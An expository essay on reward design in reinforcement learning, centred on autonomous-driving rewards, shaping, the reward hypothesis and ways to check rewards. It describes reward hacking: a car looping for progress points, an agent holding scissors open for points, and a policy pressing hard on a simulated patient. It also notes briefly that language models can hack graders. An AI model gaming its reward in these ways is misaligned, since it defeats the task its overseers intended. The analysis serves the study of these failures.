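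Even a single aim can be hard to measure. The obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same 50% average to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues, who make this comparison, would much rather use the second. Obedience to the law is even harder to measure, because penalties come as fines, lost time or imprisonment, with no agreed conversion between them.

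Knox and colleagues propose expressing the whole reward in money. Governments already do this for the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. At that rate, a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone should reduce the agent's reward by $11.60. Using money makes the trade-offs explicit and open to challenge, but someone still has to put a price on frightening a passenger or blocking a cycle lane.

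### Outcomes, hints and reward hacking

All of these terms are meant to measure outcomes that people care about. Many rewards also contain hints about how to achieve those outcomes, such as a bonus for staying near the lane centre. Researchers call this reward shaping. They use it because an agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never reach a destination ten kilometres away, so a reward for arrival alone would teach it nothing. Knox and colleagues nevertheless recommend a rule from the standard textbooks, which they condense to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

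Whether people value a reward term for its own sake matters when terms conflict. If fuel and collisions both matter to people and have the right weights, using more fuel to avoid a collision improves the drive overall. Nobody values lane position for its own sake, so an agent that gives up something valuable to stay in the centre of the lane increases its return but makes the drive worse.

A reward meant as a hint can even lead the agent to ignore the task. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a destination 200 metres away, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 50 points on arrival. Driving straight there earns 250 points. Driving round a circle 20 metres across earns 20 points per lap, because each lap brings the car 20 metres closer before taking it back. After 13 laps, which take less than three minutes at 18 km/h, the car has earned 260 points and is back where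 it started.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Knox and colleagues describe looping for progress points as a common form of it, but they dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. To find such flaws, they suggest taking an observed drive with undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. They found no blatant loopholes in published driving rewards, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error. Reward hacking also arises when a language model learns from a grader, the program or model that scores its work.

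The circling car stops profiting if it loses a point for every metre it moves away, because each lap then adds up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

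F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted sum of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

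The condition that the potential be zero in final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential is the number of metres covered so far, and a car crashes after 100 metres. If the potential stays at 100 after the crash, the car keeps roughly 100 points for getting that far. If the potential is set to zero, the car loses those points in the last step. It also loses the points for distance when it reaches the destination, and keeps only the real reward for arriving.

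A lane-keeping reward can also take this form. A common version instead deducts one point per step for each metre the car is from the lane centre, so a car that spends 30 steps one metre off-centre to pass a parked van loses 30 points. If the potential is minus the distance from the centre, and discounting is ignored, the car loses 1 point when it moves out and regains it when it returns.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of future return. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which can speed up learning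 or slow it down. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can change which policy a limited training run finds.

### A crash halfway or a car left parked

Driving researchers made little use of this guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they relied mainly on writing to the authors.

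Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. The shaping encouraged behaviours such as passing other vehicles, not changing lanes and steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee. One racing agent's designers reported that their cars missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

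Next, Knox and colleagues checked whether each reward ranked a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, as almost anyone would. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each percent of the route it completes and loses 30 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, while a car that stays parked scores zero. The crash scores higher because the penalty removes only part of what the car has already earned, even though the designer may have thought 30 points was a serious penalty.

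### How many kilometres per crash

The two remaining rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but that says little about how much risk they tolerate. For this, Knox and colleagues added a third outcome, a successful trip, and asked how likely success must be before driving is as good as staying parked. If G is the return of a whole drive and p the probability of success, the break-even point satisfies

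p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a crash, while staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of success, driving breaks even with staying parked when 100p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p is one half, or one successful trip for every crash. If the crash comes halfway through the trip, the two trips cover 10 and 5 kilometres, so this reward treats driving as acceptable at one crash per 15 kilometres.

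In general, if a crashed trip is worth −C points, the break-even ratio of successful trips to crashes is C/100, and

kilometres per crash = 10 × (C/100 + 0.5)

For one crash per million kilometres, C must be 9,999,950 points. C covers the whole trip, so if the car has earned 50 points of progress when it crashes, the collision penalty must be 50 points larger than C.

Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates acceptable under the nine rewards with those of American drivers, using police-reported collisions. They estimated the rate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the teenage crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often per kilometre as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

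These figures come from a small, arbitrary selection of ten papers from 2020 or earlier. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Police reports miss minor collisions, so the human figures look better than they should, though probably not by a factor of 2,000.

Falling below the threshold also doesn't mean that a trained policy will crash that often. The agent still loses points in a collision, so it gains by avoiding one whenever that takes little away from its other rewards. The penalty matters most when safety conflicts with those rewards. With 100 points for success and −100 for a crash, turning a success into a crash loses 200 points, so a shortcut that earns 1 extra point is worth taking if it raises the crash risk by less than half a percentage point. With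 a penalty of 10 million, the same shortcut is worth taking only if it raises the risk by less than about one in 10 million.

### When the penalty keeps the car parked

Designers may have chosen small penalties because an agent crashes often when it starts learning. Knox and colleagues discuss this as the main objection to large penalties. Suppose an early policy crashes on one trip in 100. With the small penalty, it averages 99 − 1 = 98 points per trip, so driving scores better than staying parked and the agent keeps practising. With the 10-million-point penalty, it loses an average of about 99,900 points per trip. The agent correctly learns to stay parked and never gets the practice that would make it safer.

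Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually. In the example, a policy that crashes once in 100 trips breaks even at a penalty of 9,900 points, and one that crashes once in 10,000 trips breaks even at 999,900. If the penalty stays below the current policy's break-even point, the agent keeps driving while it improves. The lower penalties are temporary shaping, and the true reward keeps its full penalty throughout.

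This answers the objection in principle, because it separates what counts as acceptable driving from what helps a beginner learn. But Knox and colleagues didn't test the schedule, and they list a demonstration as future work. The large crash penalty is also hard to learn from. At one crash per million kilometres, a car on 10-kilometre trips crashes about once in 100,000 trips, so nearly all of its training happens without the penalty, the most important term in the reward, ever being applied.

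### Driving rewards since 2024

Later reviews describe much the same problems. Abouelazm and colleagues found no full framework for validating a driving reward, only the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical in complex traffic. They also note that progress and safety conflict when an obstacle blocks the road. If the reward subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second of waiting and 100 points for a collision, a car that waits more than 100 seconds loses more points than one that drives into the obstacle at once.

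*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reward shaping as effective despite its theoretical drawbacks, and calls reward design an open problem. For example, adding a lane-centre bonus to existing safety terms can leave an agent stuck behind slow vehicles. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists many different reward terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

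Small collision penalties are still in use. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car at an intersection earns 100 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision. If only these two terms counted and a parked car scored zero, driving would break even at two collisions for every arrival. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By the same calculation, driving would break even at five collisions with pedestrians or cyclists for every three arrivals. Both rewards also include terms for every step, so their actual break-even points differ from these. The larger penalty for hitting pedestrians and cyclists does at least address Abouelazm and colleagues' criticism that rewards ignore the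 severity of a collision.

Some papers from 2026 still add separate terms together, while others try different structures. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress, speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre and a final reward or penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead calculates a reward for each tenth of a second by multiplying progress along the route by factors such as speed, lane alignment, time to collision and comfort. Each factor is between 0.1 and 1, though comfort never falls below 0.5. If two factors are at 0.5 and the rest are at 1, the car keeps only a quarter of its progress points, so fast driving can't fully compensate for bad driving as it can in a sum. A collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, replaces the whole return for a 3.2-second stretch with −5. Near misses lead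 to smaller deductions.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) give each simulated car its own randomly drawn penalty weights for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, to fill the simulator with diverse drivers, some of them reckless. The policy receives most of these weights as inputs. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint and loses between 0 and 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, the value of up to eight waypoints. Anyone putting such a policy on a road would still have to choose the weights.

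### Whether one number can express any goal

None of the flaws so far proves that a single number is inadequate. A larger penalty would have ranked the parked car above the crash in all nine rewards. But researchers disagree about whether every goal can be expressed as a reward.

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the optimistic view. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives. Murphy observes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. If the goal is to follow one particular policy, for instance, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. Such a reward is of little use in practice,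 because the designer must already know the right action in every state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers richer tasks, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all score higher than the rest. It proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent can pick any of the four directions but must stick to it.

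A smaller version shows why. A car has to pass two bollards, and it should pass both on the left or both on the right. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first bollard on the left or right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second, with any discount included. Both acceptable policies must beat both unacceptable ones, so

L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂

The first inequality requires L₂ to be greater than R₂, and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. If the state also records which side the car chose first, the reward for the second bollard can depend on whether the sides match, which solves the problem. A goal may therefore seem impossible to express as a reward because the designer left something out of the state.

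For a small environment with known transition probabilities, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues efficiently finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and looks for rewards that rank the acceptable policies higher. In tests on randomly generated environments, most with four states and three actions, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all settings, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. However, the tasks were also random, so the results are little evidence of how often a goal that people actually have would be inexpressible.

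Another of their theorems, more relevant to edge cases, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer who writes a reward for a simulator therefore can't assume that it expresses the same task on real streets.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from a different idea of a goal. For them, a goal is a preference between possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over such histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

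- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
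- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step.

The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for maximising expected utility. The fifth makes it possible to split that utility into rewards for single steps. The value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

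u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the discount factor γ(t) can differ from step to step.

The bollard task violates the fifth condition, because the better side at the second bollard is whichever side the agent took at the first. Under that condition, putting the same first step before two continuations may weaken or erase a preference between them, but changing that first step can't reverse the preference. Abel and colleagues also gave examples in which the task prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude these from the start, because they count two policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

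The two papers are therefore compatible. Abel and colleagues show that not every set of acceptable policies can be expressed as a reward, and Bowling and colleagues state which preferences can. Researchers still disagree about whether reasonable goals always meet the five conditions.

A goal with a safety limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as much progress as possible, provided that the chance of a crash stays below 1%. A fast policy earns 100 progress points with a crash risk of 1.5%, and a slow one earns 60 with a risk of 0.5%, so the company chooses the slow one. If the company instead tosses a coin before each trip and leaves the car parked on tails, the fast policy's overall risk falls to 0.75%, which is within the limit. The fast policy now earns 50 points on average and the slow one 30, so the company's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar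 example to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

A defender of the hypothesis can argue that the preference is unreasonable, because tossing a coin doesn't make the fast trips any safer. A critic can answer that regulators routinely set limits of this kind and that people can have good reasons for wanting them.

Strict priorities conflict with continuity. If no amount of progress can justify additional collision risk, there is no break-even point, and the indifference test of Knox and colleagues has no answer. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for such ordered goals, in which a lower-ranked aim matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. Taken literally, strictly prioritizing collision avoidance would rule out driving, since every trip carries some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system that ranks its aims but gives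 each a threshold, and people have to tune the thresholds by hand, much as they would tune weights.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness and to the assumption that all values share a common scale. Someone may have no view on how a pedestrian's fright compares with a passenger's lost time, which is different from finding the two equally bad, but a scalar reward must make one worse or the two equal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions, rather than single counterexamples, for three classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

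*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have "axiomatically settled" the original reward hypothesis, but argues that open-ended evolution is a form of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was never meant to cover. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), expressiveness is only one criterion for judging a way of stating goals, and much of the history of rewards has had more to do with the computations they make possible.

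Bowling and colleagues give an example of this trade-off. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a suitable reward still exists. After each step, the agent receives the change in the value of its whole history. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. For the two bollards, remembering one earlier choice is enough. For a goal such as treating other road users fairly over a whole journey, the designer has to work out which earlier events matter and then add them to the state.

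## How designers make these choices and how others can check them

Even when a suitable reward exists, most designers have to find it by experiment, because no theorem determines whether the penalty for a collision should be 50 points or 5,000. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, then change the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated versions of this loop and mentions its joking nickname, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

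### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues report that trial and error is pervasive in the driving research they reviewed, and they found no formal account of how designers judge a reward. In their informal description, designers look at the trained policies, decide whether they like the behaviour, and consider which part of the reward might explain what they dislike. Outsiders can rarely retrace these steps, because nine of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely omit part of the problem description.

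The loop corrects only the failures that a designer sees. If the designer watches 100 simulated drives after each change, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 drives has a 1% chance of appearing. The loop can also fit the reward to one learning algorithm. A bonus for staying in the lane centre may help an algorithm that explores badly but worsen the results of a better one. Knox and colleagues recommend using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes and to tune shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the reward.

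Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied both problems in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They found that designers can overfit a reward to one algorithm and its settings. They also found that practitioners tend to judge how good each situation is on its own, which leads to rewards that describe the wrong task because the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over many situations.

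In their test problem, Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It cannot eat while thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step. The goal is to spend as much time as possible without hunger, and the designer sets a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

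Suppose a designer gives 1 point when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and −1 when it is both. The best policy under this reward can be never to eat, even though the order of the values looks right. For simplicity, assume that thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink and that the food is three steps from the water. An agent that goes back and forth between them spends three steps walking to the food, seven eating, and four walking back and drinking. It earns 1.5 + 7 − 4 = 4.5 points in 14 steps, or 0.32 per step. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 points in 11 steps, or 0.36 per step.

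### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can catch some of these mistakes before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose asking someone who knows the task to compare recorded episodes, or trajectories, in pairs. The designer then calculates each trajectory's return under the proposed reward and checks whether the returns put the pairs in the same order. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

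σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Potential-based shaping does not change it as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situations.

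Their driving example has four items: a successful trip worth 10 points, a parked car worth 0, a crash worth −50, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points, so it ranks above parking under this reward, but most people would rather park. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by the six pairs gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

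Doubling the crash penalty to 100 points lowers the gamble's value to −1 and raises the coefficient to a perfect 1. But a policy that crashes once in 100 trips is still worth 8.9 points under this reward, far more than parking. The coefficient reflects only the risks that someone included in the pairs. It also counts every pair equally, so one reversed pair out of 148 lowers it only to 0.99, even if that pair is the only one that involves a death.

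In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. The test favored the coefficient because the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better.

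In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had provided the expert's preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. All 11 practitioners saw the return of every clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

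That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one participant's reward always worked and the other four participants' rewards never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

### Choosing tests that expose a bad reward

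A ranking of existing clips can't reveal a problem that none of the clips shows. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, therefore have the computer propose new test environments. Their method treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants, valid only for the environments tested so far. If w is the set of weights the designer wrote and w* the set that would express the real goal, they assume

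P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β[R*(ξ₁) + … + R*(ξₙ)])

where ξᵢ is the drive that w produces in test environment i, R* is the return of that drive under w*, and β describes how reliably the designer picks good weights. In other words, designers tend to write weights that produce good drives in the environments they have looked at.

The computer works backwards from this formula, keeping a set of candidates for w* and giving more weight to those that fit the designer's choices. It estimates how much the designer's next answer would narrow down the candidates in each possible new environment, then proposes the environment that would narrow them down the most. The designer checks the drive there and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

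An environment that looks easy can be the most informative. In dense traffic, for example, two candidate rewards may both keep the car in its lane because there is no gap to enter. On a quieter road, one may make the car wait for a wide gap while the other makes it squeeze into a narrow one. In He and Dragan's simulation, where the car has to merge into the leftmost lane, the method found that the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A rule that picked environments with many close obstacles tended to repeat similar scenes, often ones that earlier revisions had already dealt with.

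He and Dragan also tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Each expert had ten minutes to learn the reward's features and then revised rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the environments the method proposed led to fewer violations in new environments than those designed with random or difficult ones. In some of the drives that the experts rated worst, the car narrowly missed a collision but committed none of the seven violations, so a search for violations would have missed these drives.

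The method needs a simulator with a range of environments that covers the ones the car will meet, and it solves a driving problem for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. This was feasible for a simple car model with known dynamics, but He and Dragan say it is intractable to run full reinforcement learning inside that calculation. They also assume that some combination of the available features expresses the right behaviour everywhere, so if a feature is missing, the designer has to notice and add it.

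### Checking the states and actions

Most of these tools examine the reward and assume the rest of the formalisation is sound. *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Xu and Chen, 2021) checks the states and actions by testing whether at least one feature of the state helps predict the reward and whether the agent's actions can change that feature.

To test this, they collect data from an agent that acts at random, then train ten neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. They replace one feature with its average value and measure how much worse the reward predictions become. They then shuffle the actions and measure how much the predicted next states change. A second set of networks, trained on shuffled actions, shows how much change to expect by chance.

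Xu and Chen's tool gave the expected answers in all seven of their artificial environments, but one of these shows a weakness. In that environment, a hidden factor determines the reward's probabilities and also influences the state, so the state predicts the reward. The agent's actions change the state too, but they cannot affect the reward. The tool still accepts this formalisation, a limit that Xu and Chen acknowledge. They also warn that the default threshold is too strict for a feature that responds to actions in only 10% of situations, which could easily be true of a feature that matters only in emergencies. It would also be unacceptable to collect data by taking random actions with sepsis patients.

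A more direct check is to write a second formalisation that an equally competent designer might have chosen, and train policies under both. The designer should train several policies for each, because two runs with the same formalisation can also produce different policies. The designer then tests all the policies in the same situations, and a person examines those situations where the two groups act differently. The sepsis studies that varied the step length and other design choices came close to this check, although they mainly compared overall performance and doses.

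Individual disagreements between two policies matter more than how often they occur. In the example of pedestrians at the kerb, policies trained with and without the distinction between risky and harmless pedestrians act alike in 98% of encounters, but all of the collisions happen in the other 2%. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both formalisations may omit the same thing. If neither includes the lorry behind the car, both policies may brake as hard as they would if the road behind were clear.

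### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write code, so they can take over the designer's part of the loop. Eureka, one of the best-known systems for this, gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's code. The model writes several rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and the next round starts from the reward whose policy performed best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one run in which the first eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

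In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewards fail on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. They distinguish between rewards the agent learns almost nothing from and rewards it can hack.

| System | Agent learns almost nothing | Agent hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

URDP is a later system that adds a statistical search for good weights. In one case of reward hacking, the language model's reward gave points for open scissors, so the agent held the scissors slightly open to collect points without finishing the task. The percentages refer to the rewards the systems generated, many of which the systems would discard after training, so the percentages overstate how often the final choice fails. They also come from researchers promoting a competing method, who give no raw counts and no matching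 figures for that method.

Discarding the bad candidates works only if the performance measure detects the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, using the same language model to write all the rewards. In one task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences, but not on the main measure.

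The benchmark for humanoid robots had a similar flaw. Nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% of the reference reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. The only raters were two of the researchers, so their judgements are weaker evidence in less obvious cases.

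Having a model judge videos instead of using a fixed score has its own problems. Human ratings of whether a policy had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78), but weakly for tasks such as scratching and bathing a patient (0.36). Contact force is hard for both people and models to see on video. In one part of the study, a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome, and nobody noticed until a person looked at the clips.

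More elaborate search doesn't reliably help either. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly improved performance. All four were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model or keeping the version of a policy with the highest return. Because one language model wrote all the rewards, we can't tell from the comparison whether these results hold for other models.

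### What happens when people's preferences supply the reward

Designers can also avoid writing the reward by having an algorithm learn it from people's comparisons. In the usual method, people choose the better of two trajectories, and the algorithm looks for a reward that makes their choices likely. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under the learned reward, the assumed probability that a person prefers the first is

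exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

Muslimani and colleagues avoided some of these choices in experiments with two simulated robots, Hopper and Reacher. They trained a neural network to calculate the reward directly from the state and action, so nobody had to pick features or weights. But the resulting policies performed much worse than policies trained with the simulators' built-in rewards. For Hopper, the average return was 1,011 with the learned reward and 2,540 with the built-in one.

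In Lunar Lander, the designers supplied the eight features and the algorithm learned the weights. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the designers decided which one or two weights the algorithm could change and fixed the rest. They also decided what counted as a preference. To teach fast driving, they ranked the drives in each of 1,429 pairs by lap time, without asking anyone which drive looked better.

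The formula for fitting the reward turned out to matter as much as a hand-picked weight. Muslimani and colleagues compared the usual method, cross-entropy, with a new one called Soft-TAC, which maximises the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score reacts to differences in return. With identical preference data for fast driving, cross-entropy gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5, while Soft-TAC gave it 7. The policy trained with Soft-TAC was faster, but the designer had to choose the formula.

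The two formulas also differ in how strongly they correct the learned reward when it contradicts a person's comparison. Suppose the learned reward ranks a pair the wrong way round by 5 points. With α = 1, the gradient for correcting that pair is about 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC's tiny correction is sensible if the person clicked the wrong button. But if the pair contains the only clip in which a normally good manoeuvre ends in a crash, Soft-TAC almost ignores the most important comparison in the data.

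So designers mostly use their judgement to choose the clips, the people who compare them and the fitting method, instead of the weights. A learned reward can also reproduce preferences that others would reject. Both methods learned a collision penalty close to zero from comparisons that favoured aggressive racing. That suits a video game, but it shows how much the learned reward depends on who compares the clips.

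### Keeping a record of the choices

These checks are of little use to outsiders who don't know what the designers chose. Gilbert and colleagues propose a Reward Report to provide this information. It records what the system should achieve, how the designers translated that into states, actions and rewards, whom the system affects, how they tested it, and which failures they know about. The designers update the report whenever they change the system or it behaves unexpectedly, so that readers can see how the choices and the reasons for them developed.

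An entry for the braking system of Chae and colleagues, who did not write one, might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | Stop for pedestrians who cross, without braking for those who stay on the pavement |
| What does the reward trade off? | At 36 km/h, one collision counts as much as four or five unnecessary early stops |
| What is missing from the state? | Vehicles behind the car; any second pedestrian |
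| What is missing from training? | Pedestrians who step out, hesitate and turn back |
| Where did testing find no collisions? | Times to collision of 1.5 seconds or more, on a straight simulated road |
| What should trigger a review? | Any collision within the tested range, a new type of road, or a change to the penalties |

People would probably argue about the second row, which is a good reason to include it. The trade-off is implicit in the published formula, but few readers would work it out. Even so, a report can include only the omissions its writers have noticed, and a company may not want to publish a list of known weaknesses.

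There is no well-known case of a company publishing a Reward Report for a product in use. Developers may keep similar records internally, but the incomplete descriptions in the driving papers suggest that even researchers, who have fewer secrets to protect, don't routinely document these choices.

### Who should decide

Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to see these choices because they regard some as public decisions. A driving reward affects people who never bought the car or agreed to its terms. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among those with a stake, and point out that driving culture and values differ between regions. An engineer who sets one collision penalty for every city is making a decision on which those cities might disagree.

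There are good practical reasons to leave the numbers to engineers. The effect of a penalty depends on the discount factor, the time step and the other terms, so a technical change could alter the effect of a figure that a committee had approved. The Lunar Lander participants revised their weights dozens of times for one simple task, and nobody could hold a consultation on each revision. Even specialists struggle to predict behaviour from a formula. One participant in the Hungry-Thirsty study found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

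These objections apply to letting the public set the weights, but not to decisions about outcomes. A regulator could set an acceptable crash rate, and panels of residents could compare recorded drives, including some in which a pedestrian has to wait or a passenger arrives late. Engineers could then tune the reward as long as the resulting policy was consistent with those decisions. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient already takes such comparisons as input, although the 2026 study used only one person's preferences.

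Choices that look purely technical are harder cases. In the kerb example, leaving out where a pedestrian is looking determines whether the car brakes for the people most likely to step out, though it may seem like a way to save computing power. A regulator who sees only the average crash rate wouldn't know that this choice had put those pedestrians at risk. Engineers can make the choice, but someone outside the company needs to know about it in time to object.

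## Turning office and software work into training tasks for language models

The designer of a driving policy writes one reward and applies it to every trip, while companies that train language models for software and office work use thousands of separate tasks, each with its own instructions and its own grader to score the work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a growing market that operates largely out of public view. Outsiders can therefore see very few of the thousands of design choices they might want to object to.

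### Steps, tokens and tool calls

Early reinforcement learning on language models hardly needed a description of states. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that each episode consisted of one prompt and one response. In the newer "agentic" form, the model works through many steps, sees only part of the situation, and can call tools as well as write text. A tool call is text that another program carries out, such as a command to open a file or search a customer database.

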